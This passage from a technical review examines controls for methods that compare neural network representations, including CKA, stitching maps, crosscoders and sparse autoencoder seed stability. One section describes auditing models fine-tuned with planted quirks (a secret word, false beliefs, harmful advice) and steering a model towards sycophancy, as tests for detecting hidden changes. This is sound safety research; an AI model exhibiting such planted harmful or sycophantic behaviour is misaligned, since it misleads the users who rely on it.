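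That figure is weak evidence against CKA as a similarity index. CKA is computed from X and Y alone, so its value can't depend on the map W, and it is a mistake to cite a high CKA as evidence for a particular map. The scores for the nulls come from the original, correctly paired activations. If the researchers had recomputed CKA after pairing the inputs at random, it would have fallen, as it does in any shuffle test. Kornblith and colleagues designed the index to ignore rotations, and Csiszárik and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that this makes it unsuitable for choosing a stitch.

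The test would still have accepted 12 nulls with CKA alone, but only two with R² alone. R² is therefore a much better check of a map, but it can also fail, as it did for the map fitted on disjoint text. That map's R² might be high because the first token of every text has very large activations, whatever the text is about.

### Transferred interventions

The second test in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* checks whether a map carries over the effects of a change. The researchers alter the smaller model's activations at one position in a text, using activations from another text, and record how its next-token predictions shift. They pass the same alteration through the map W, add it to the larger model's activations, and record that model's shift. The score is the correlation between the two shifts over 480 interventions per pair of layers, after subtracting the average shift.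 A map passes if the median correlation exceeds 0.2.

All four fitted maps passed, and all 20 nulls failed. A further control kept the correct map but altered the larger model with activations from the wrong text. R² was still 0.82, but the correlation fell to −0.09, so the test result depends on the content of the alteration.

In a repeat of the comparison on three pairs of layers from ESM-2, a family of models trained on protein sequences, the descriptive test accepted 12 of 15 nulls and the intervention test rejected all 15. Two positive controls, a map from a layer to itself and a map between neighbouring layers of one model, passed in every case. The fitted maps between models of different sizes had a median R² of 0.47 but a transferred effect of nearly 1, so a map can miss about half the variance and still carry over what affects the predictions.

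An intervention test can also go wrong. An earlier version of the test replaced the activations at every position with one average, which pushed both models towards the same common words. It gave a correlation of 0.70 for a control with random tokens, and only 0.39 for the real pair. The descriptive test rejected all of the original nulls, and the researchers then replaced them with harder ones, so that test's error rate depends heavily on which nulls they chose.

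The method requires two models with the same set of possible outputs, so it cannot compare, for example, a language model with a model of chemical formulas. It has also not been tested on networks trained on different cues. If colour and shape always occur together in the data used to fit a map, the map could translate a change of colour into a change of shape, and the intervention would appear to transfer correctly.

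## Controls for joint dictionaries and matched features

A joint dictionary can contain tens of thousands of latents, each labelled as shared or as exclusive to one model. A single score for the whole dictionary wouldn't show which labels are wrong, so researchers have to test individual latents. They also have to test features individually when they match them between two separately trained dictionaries.

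### Shared latents labelled as exclusive

Minder and colleagues use the name L1 crosscoders for crosscoders that penalize the lengths of a latent's two directions. This penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model in two ways, which they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty reduces a weak contribution to nothing. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length s to a model's activations, and the crosscoder reconstructs it with length c. With squared error and a penalty of strength λ, training minimises

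(s − c)² + λc

in each model, and the minimum is at c = max(0, s − λ/2). If the concept has length 1 in a chat model and 0.3 in its base model, and λ is 0.6, the reconstructed lengths are 0.7 and 0. The formula that Minder and colleagues use to sort latents then gives 1, which means chat-only. The true lengths would give 0.85, which is below their chat-only range.

In latent decoupling, two exclusive latents take the place of one shared latent. A shared latent with activation α incurs a penalty of

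α(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

Two latents could instead always fire together at α, with one contributing only to model A and the other only to model B. Their penalties, α‖dᴬ‖ and α‖dᴮ‖, add up to the shared latent's penalty, and the reconstruction is the same, so the training loss is no lower for the shared latent than for the pair.

Minder and colleagues found both problems in an L1 crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. In 109 pairs of latents, one labelled chat-only and the other base-only, the two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts. The labels for those pairs are wrong about the direction, because both models have it, but they reflect a real difference in when the models use it.

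### Latent scaling

To detect mislabelled latents, Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent that the crosscoder labelled chat-only, with activation f(x) and chat direction d, and checks how much of that latent is present in the base model's activations. For each model, it finds the multiple β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) d − activation(x)‖²

summed over inputs x. The ratio ν = β(base) / β(chat) is near 0 for a latent that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that is equally present in both.

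The ratio combines a concept's strength and frequency. If a concept has the same strength whenever it occurs, β equals that strength times the share of the latent's active inputs on which the concept occurs. A ratio of 0.3 could mean that the base model has the concept at 30 per cent strength on all these inputs, or at full strength on 30 per cent of them.

Changing the target of the fit distinguishes complete shrinkage from latent decoupling. After complete shrinkage, the crosscoder's reconstruction of the base model lacks the concept, so the concept appears in the reconstruction error. After latent decoupling, other latents have reconstructed the concept, so it appears in the reconstruction. Latents labelled as shared served as a positive control, because their ratios should be high for both targets.

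Minder and colleagues compared the L1 crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents in each batch. BatchTopK should be less prone to latent decoupling, because a concept split across two latents takes up two of the limited places, while a shared latent takes up only one. The table covers five pairs of models before and after fine-tuning. A latent counts as mislabelled if the crosscoder assigned it only to the fine-tuned model but its ratio was above 0.6.

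| Fine-tuned model | L1, mislabelled | BatchTopK, mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 2,132 of 3,176 (67%) | 1 of 134 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 1,210 of 2,442 (50%) | 13 of 97 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,071 of 1,844 (58%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 58 of 59 (98%) | 0 of 0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 235 of 246 (96%) | 0 of 0 |

These results undermine the use of direction lengths from L1 crosscoders to count what fine-tuning added. They don't show that BatchTopK finds everything that is new. In the last two rows it labelled no latents as exclusive, so it could not have wrongly labelled any that way. Minder and colleagues also point out that BatchTopK is biased towards shared latents. A shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so it is chosen over an exclusive latent that lowers the error by 1.0 in one model.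 When Minder and colleagues chose the strongest latents separately for each model, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but the number that passed latent scaling did not increase.

Latent scaling relies on chosen cut-offs, and no one knows the true labels in these models, but a second experiment on Gemma also supports the method. Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. They took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that leaned most towards the chat model. The half with the most extreme direction lengths reduced the gap near the start of a response by 50 per cent, and the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. For the L1 crosscoder, sorting by latent scaling separated useful latents from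 useless ones, but sorting by direction length did not.

### Shared latents with unrelated directions

The opposite error can occur when the two models have never shared weights. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two five-layer language models from scratch on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. One was an ordinary (dense) model, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

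A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near 0. The researchers concluded that the standard crosscoder overestimates common structure when the two models' activations are very different. They then forced some latents to have the same direction in both models. Those latents had a similarity of about 1 by construction, but many others labelled as shared did not, and some had a similarity of about −1. The new crosscoder labelled 18,940 latents as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the dense model and 910 as exclusive to the mixture of experts.

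A similarity near 0 is weak evidence that a label is wrong here. If a copy of a network has its activations randomly rotated, it keeps every feature of the original, but each feature's direction in the copy is almost at right angles to its direction in the original. Separately trained networks also have no common set of axes, so their shared features could have similarities near 0 too. Similarities near −1 are harder to dismiss, because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost never exact opposites. Chaudhari and colleagues do not explain these negative similarities.

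A "shared" label on a crosscoder latent is weak evidence that both models represent the same concept. The crosscoder computes one activation per latent from both models together, and the label means only that the latent's two directions, one for each model, have similar lengths. The two directions could represent different concepts that happen to occur on the same inputs. A researcher could test for this by computing the latent's activation from each model separately and checking whether it fires on the same inputs.

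Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture of experts has fewer features of its own. They don't report a crosscoder for two dense models with different seeds. This control would show how many exclusive latents appear when the architecture is the same.

### Crosscoders on planted features

Nobody knows the correct label for a latent of a real model, so Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations from features they had chosen themselves. Their toy model works as follows:

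1. Draw 2,048 random directions of length 1 in a space of 256 dimensions. Each direction stands for a concept.
2. Make about 51 concepts exclusive to model A, another 51 exclusive to model B, and the rest shared.
3. For each data point, choose a small random set of active concepts and give each a random strength between 0 and 1. Some concepts are more frequent than others, and some tend to occur together.
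4. Add up the active concepts that A has, plus a little noise, to get A's activations.
5. For B, first transform every concept c into Mc + b, where M is a random matrix and b a random vector, and rescale the results to a typical length of 1. Then add up the active concepts that B has.

The transformation stands in for a difference in architecture. Besides rotating the space, a random matrix of this kind roughly doubles the length of vectors in some directions and shrinks them almost to zero in others.

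A latent recovers a concept if their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.8. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.06, so a match by chance is practically impossible. A latent is exclusive to A if its relative decoder norm is above 0.8, and exclusive to B if it is below 0.2.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared three kinds of BatchTopK crosscoder, using 800 million pairs of activations and five seeds. The first was the standard version. The second, the designated shared feature (DSF) crosscoder, forces a tenth of its latents to have the same direction in both models and lets them fire more often. The third, their own dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), divides the latents before training into one group for model A, one for model B and one for both. A latent in A's group can't contribute to B.

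Of the three crosscoders, the DFC recovered the largest share of the concepts exclusive to one model. Its lead was greatest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, which the paper describes as the most realistic case. All three learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC. Standard training favours shared concepts because learning one lowers the error in both models, whereas learning an exclusive concept lowers it in only one.

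The DFC also generally assigned more latents to one model by mistake. Some of them recovered a shared concept, and others recovered no concept. This happens partly because the researcher decides how many exclusive latents there will be. If a group had 102 latents for 51 exclusive concepts, at least half would have to be duplicates or mistakes. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more mistakes because they use the method to look for safety problems, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a spurious one. A researcher estimating how much two models share can't accept more mistakes in order to miss fewer differences.

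The toy model puts the DSF crosscoder at a disadvantage because the transformation gives each shared concept a different direction in each model, while the DSF crosscoder requires identical directions. Its low recovery rate here is weak evidence about how well it compares a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, which is the use its designers intended.

On real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken had to use indirect tests. As a positive control for the shared latents, they took a direction that makes Llama 3.1 8B sycophantic, translated it into the activation space of Qwen3-8B through the ten best-aligned shared latents, and added it to Qwen's activations. Qwen then became sycophantic in much the same way. The direction did not come from the crosscoder, and its similarity to any single latent was at most 0.38.

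To test whether a latent was exclusive to one model, they used a separately trained linear map to carry its direction to the other model. They then added the direction to each model's activations, and an AI judge rated how similar the two models' responses were. DFC latents failed to transfer more often than the most extreme latents of a standard crosscoder. But a latent can also fail to transfer because the map is inaccurate for that direction, even if the other model has the feature.

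Some exclusive features also depended on the seed. Qwen's latent for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives appeared in all three DFCs that differed only in seed, but Llama's latent for American exceptionalism appeared in only two of them.

### Identical models and known changes

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) designed the crosscoder in *Delta-Crosscoder* to detect small changes from fine-tuning on a narrow topic. It is also trained to reproduce the difference between the two models' activations using only latents that aren't reserved as shared. A method designed to find differences may also report differences that don't exist, so they tested it with both positive and negative controls.

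In the control without differences, the two models were identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative decoder norms of the latents not reserved as shared stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so no latent looked exclusive to either copy. This is an easy test because identical models have identical activations on the same text, so the difference to be reproduced is always 0. Two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different seeds would be a harder test, because their activations would differ without any meaningful difference in what they had learned.

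For the case with differences, Kassem and colleagues used ten models fine-tuned to have a specific quirk, such as a false belief about baking cakes, a secret word, a preference for cats, or a habit of giving harmful advice. For each model, they took the three latents with the most extreme relative decoder norms. A method succeeded if at least one of these latents fired on text related to the quirk and changed the relevant behaviour when added or subtracted. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded for all ten models and the DSF crosscoder for six. Two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded for four each, although the paper's list for one of them names five. The failures are false negatives, since the method missed a real change, though the paper calls them false positives.

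The test is less strict about individual latents. In most of the ten models, only the highest-ranked of the three candidate latents had a systematic effect on behaviour. An extreme relative decoder norm is therefore a reason to examine a latent, but it does not prove that the latent affects behaviour.

The experiments also show that a latent labeled "exclusive" to the fine-tuned model may still affect the original model's behavior. For the false beliefs and the harmful advice, adding the latent's direction to the original model made it behave like the fine-tuned one. The original model's later layers could therefore already respond to the direction, even though the model rarely produced it by itself.

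### Dictionaries that differ only in seed

Researchers can also train a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and then look for matching latents. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model are a positive control for this approach. Everything in the activations is shared, so a perfect method would find a match for every latent.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, showed that actual match rates are far lower. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the starting weights. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each latent with exactly one latent in the other SAE, maximizing the average cosine similarity.

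Each SAE latent has an encoder vector, which determines when the latent fires, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

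Any comparison of different models needs the match rate between two SAEs from the same model as its ceiling. If two SAEs from the same model matched on only 30 per cent of their latents, a 25 per cent match between SAEs from different models would be close to the most that the method could find, so it would not show that the models have little in common.

The ceiling depends on the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared with other seeds. They counted a latent as reappearing if the decoder similarity was at least 0.7, and ignored the encoder. They called latents stable if they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and unstable if in at most 5 per cent. The table covers three types of SAE with about 60 latents active per token.

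| Type of SAE | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
| TopK (a fixed number of active latents) | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |

The L1 penalty causes many false labels in crosscoders, but among ordinary SAEs, those trained with it have the most reproducible latents. They also explain the least variance. Paulo and Belrose also found L1 SAEs more stable than TopK ones. This helps to explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller L1 SAEs, reported that different seeds shared over 90 per cent of their latents. Even after longer training, on 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of TopK latents were still unstable.

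A latent's interpretability is a poor guide to whether it will reappear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent that fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. An automatic check rated this description accurate, but the latent's partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on something else.

### Removing a feature and its match

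Two latents can have the same direction but fire on different inputs, so a high decoder similarity doesn't establish that they do the same job. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared what happens when each one is removed. The experiments used the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li subtracted a latent's contribution from one layer, ran the later layers and recorded the change δ in the output. Removing the latent's partner from another SAE gave a second change, δ′. The pair passed if

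Σ ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

with both sums over a set of pictures that played no part in training the SAEs.

Li first checked the test on altered copies of each SAE. In one copy, the latents were reordered and their weights rescaled without changing their contributions. All 640 pairs passed, as they should. In another, each latent kept its decoder direction but fired when a different latent should have. None of the 640 pairs passed, even though their decoder similarities were still exactly 1.

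The main experiment included three negative controls. For the first, Li re-paired the latents at random, giving each the partner of another latent. For the second, the other SAE's decoder directions stayed random throughout training. For the third, the other SAE was trained on random Gaussian data with the same variances and correlations as the real activations. The table gives the number of pairs that passed.

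| Pairs | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, smaller SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched, of 2,560 | 304 | 1,057 | 1,790 |
| Matched, of the 512 used for re-pairing | 54 | 230 | 356 |
| Re-paired at random, of 1,536 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions, of 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian data, of 2,560 | Not trained | 0 | 1 |

None of the 4,608 re-paired latents passed, but this control, added by Li after seeing the main results, is lenient. Two latents picked at random usually have nearly unrelated directions, so removing them changes different things. The result shows that the test doesn't accept every pair, but it could still accept any two latents with similar directions. The Gaussian control is stricter because the algorithm can still pick the best partner from thousands of latents that fit the overall shape of the data. Only one pair in 5,120 passed.

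Matched latents often failed too. At layer 6 of DINOv2, only 512 of the 2,560 pairs had encoder and decoder similarities above 0.7, and 208 of those 512 did not pass. A formula that Li derives for the edited layer helps to explain this. If c is the decoder similarity, ρ the similarity of the two latents' activations over all inputs, and r the ratio of their strengths, the relative difference between what the two latents contribute is

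1 + r² − 2rcρ

The difference is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². It can fall to 0.25 only if cρ is at least 0.87. If the decoder similarity c is 0.7, the difference is at least 0.51, even when the two latents fire in exactly the same pattern. The usual threshold for a match is therefore too low to guarantee that two latents are interchangeable. In Li's experiments on the first set of test pictures, a rule based on this formula predicted the result without running the later layers, and was wrong for at most 1.3 per cent of pairs.

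### Unstable latents and shared subspaces

A latent without a match may still represent something that the other SAE contains in another form. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in GPT-2 spread over about 59 to 65 per cent of the dimensions of the space, compared with 80 per cent for stable ones. The main directions of one SAE's unstable latents also accounted for those in other SAEs almost as well as for its own. They conclude that different SAEs often describe the same region of the space with different sets of directions.

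The evidence is strongest when there are few directions, because a random subspace with r of the d available dimensions captures r/d of the variance on average. A subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions would therefore capture about 60 per cent of the variance by chance.

They also tested the idea on 100 planted feature directions in a space of 32 dimensions. Eighty directions were unrestricted, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25 per cent of the time, which is about how often a randomly chosen direction in the plane would meet the threshold of 0.7. All the SAEs were trained on data with the same planted features, so a method that matches single latents would miss sharing that is certainly there and that a comparison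 of subspaces would reveal.

Li's results limit how much this explanation can account for. If another SAE only divided the same region differently, a combination of its latents should be able to replace the unmatched one. Li fitted a weighted sum of all the latents in the second SAE to the contribution of each latent in the first. With this fit, at most 11 of the pairs with a similarity of 0.7 or less passed in any of the three settings, out of 2,048, 1,222 and 544. The two SAEs may cover the same region, but the second one's firing patterns can't be combined to reproduce the first one's. The studies used different models and types of SAE, so unmatched latents could also have different causes in each.

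Unmatched latents seem to matter less for the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed stable latents from the reconstruction and, in a separate test, removed four times as many unstable ones to make up for their lower frequency. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more. A low match rate can therefore exaggerate the difference between two SAEs, because it counts every latent equally.

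### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs can also produce latents with plausible automatic explanations when trained on randomly initialised transformers. This can happen because even an untrained model gives each word its own vector, which an SAE can learn to recognise.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on an untrained GPT-2 to test whether reproducibility distinguishes a trained model from an untrained one. A large share of latents remained stable across seeds for the trained GPT-2, but that share collapsed for the untrained one over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Automatic explanations could still score high for the untrained model. Stability across seeds is therefore at least some evidence that a feature was learned, but an accurate explanation is not.

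This control compares SAEs trained on the same random model. A claim that features are universal across models needs a control that compares SAEs trained on two separate random models. Since the two models don't share axes, researchers usually match latents by whether they fire on the same inputs. Two random models could score high on that measure, as they can on CKA, because a latent for the word "the" would fire on the same tokens in both.

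### Published matches and their baselines

A seed control has already cast doubt on one published result. Balagansky and colleagues reported in 2024 that they could match SAE latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using SAEs from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the matches probably depend on it. Latent 500 in one layer would have started with the same weights as latent 500 in the next, so some of the similarity could be left over from the start of training.

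The common seed may not explain all of these matches. Gerasimov and colleagues, including Balagansky, found that the GPT-2 latents with a match in the next layer were mostly stable, meaning that they reappear whatever the seed. Such latents can be matched without a common seed.

Joint training creates a similar problem. Thasarathan and colleagues trained one SAE on several vision models at once, which, as Li notes, aligns the models' concepts by construction. The alignment can be useful, but researchers can't cite it as evidence that the models have the same concepts. Longon and colleagues avoided this problem by training a separate SAE for each network. They used untrained SAEs as a baseline, but they would have needed several trained SAEs per network to provide a ceiling.

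### From toy models to real activations

Good results on planted features may not carry over to real models, because the toy data satisfy assumptions that real activations may violate. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's toy model, concepts are random directions spread evenly over the space, and activations are simple sums of them. Real features may instead lie close together in subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues show with a planted example that this arrangement alone can prevent an SAE from recovering the features, even in a space of only 32 dimensions.

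The relation between the two toy models is also simpler than that between two real models. A single linear transformation, plus a constant, maps every shared concept of A to the matching concept of B, but such a transformation may not exist between Llama and Qwen. Each toy concept is also either fully present in a model or absent, while fine-tuning often changes only how strongly or how often a model uses a concept. Minder and colleagues found such intermediate cases in Gemma, which an analysis with only two labels cannot classify correctly.

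Real data also pose two technical problems that Jiralerspong and Bricken's toy data don't. Some of Qwen's activation vectors were up to ten times as long as the median, so they excluded any vector more than twice the median length from training. The two models also split text into tokens differently, so they had to align the tokens first.

The fine-tuned models of Kassem and colleagues come closer to real conditions because their activations are real. The researchers know which behaviour changed. They don't know how many features the change involved or which directions represent it, so they can tell whether a method found something relevant but not what share of the change it found. One way to measure that share would be to record activations from two real models and add known directions to them, some to both models and some to only one. Researchers would then know which added directions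 were shared and which were not, although these directions might be easier to find than features the models had learned themselves.
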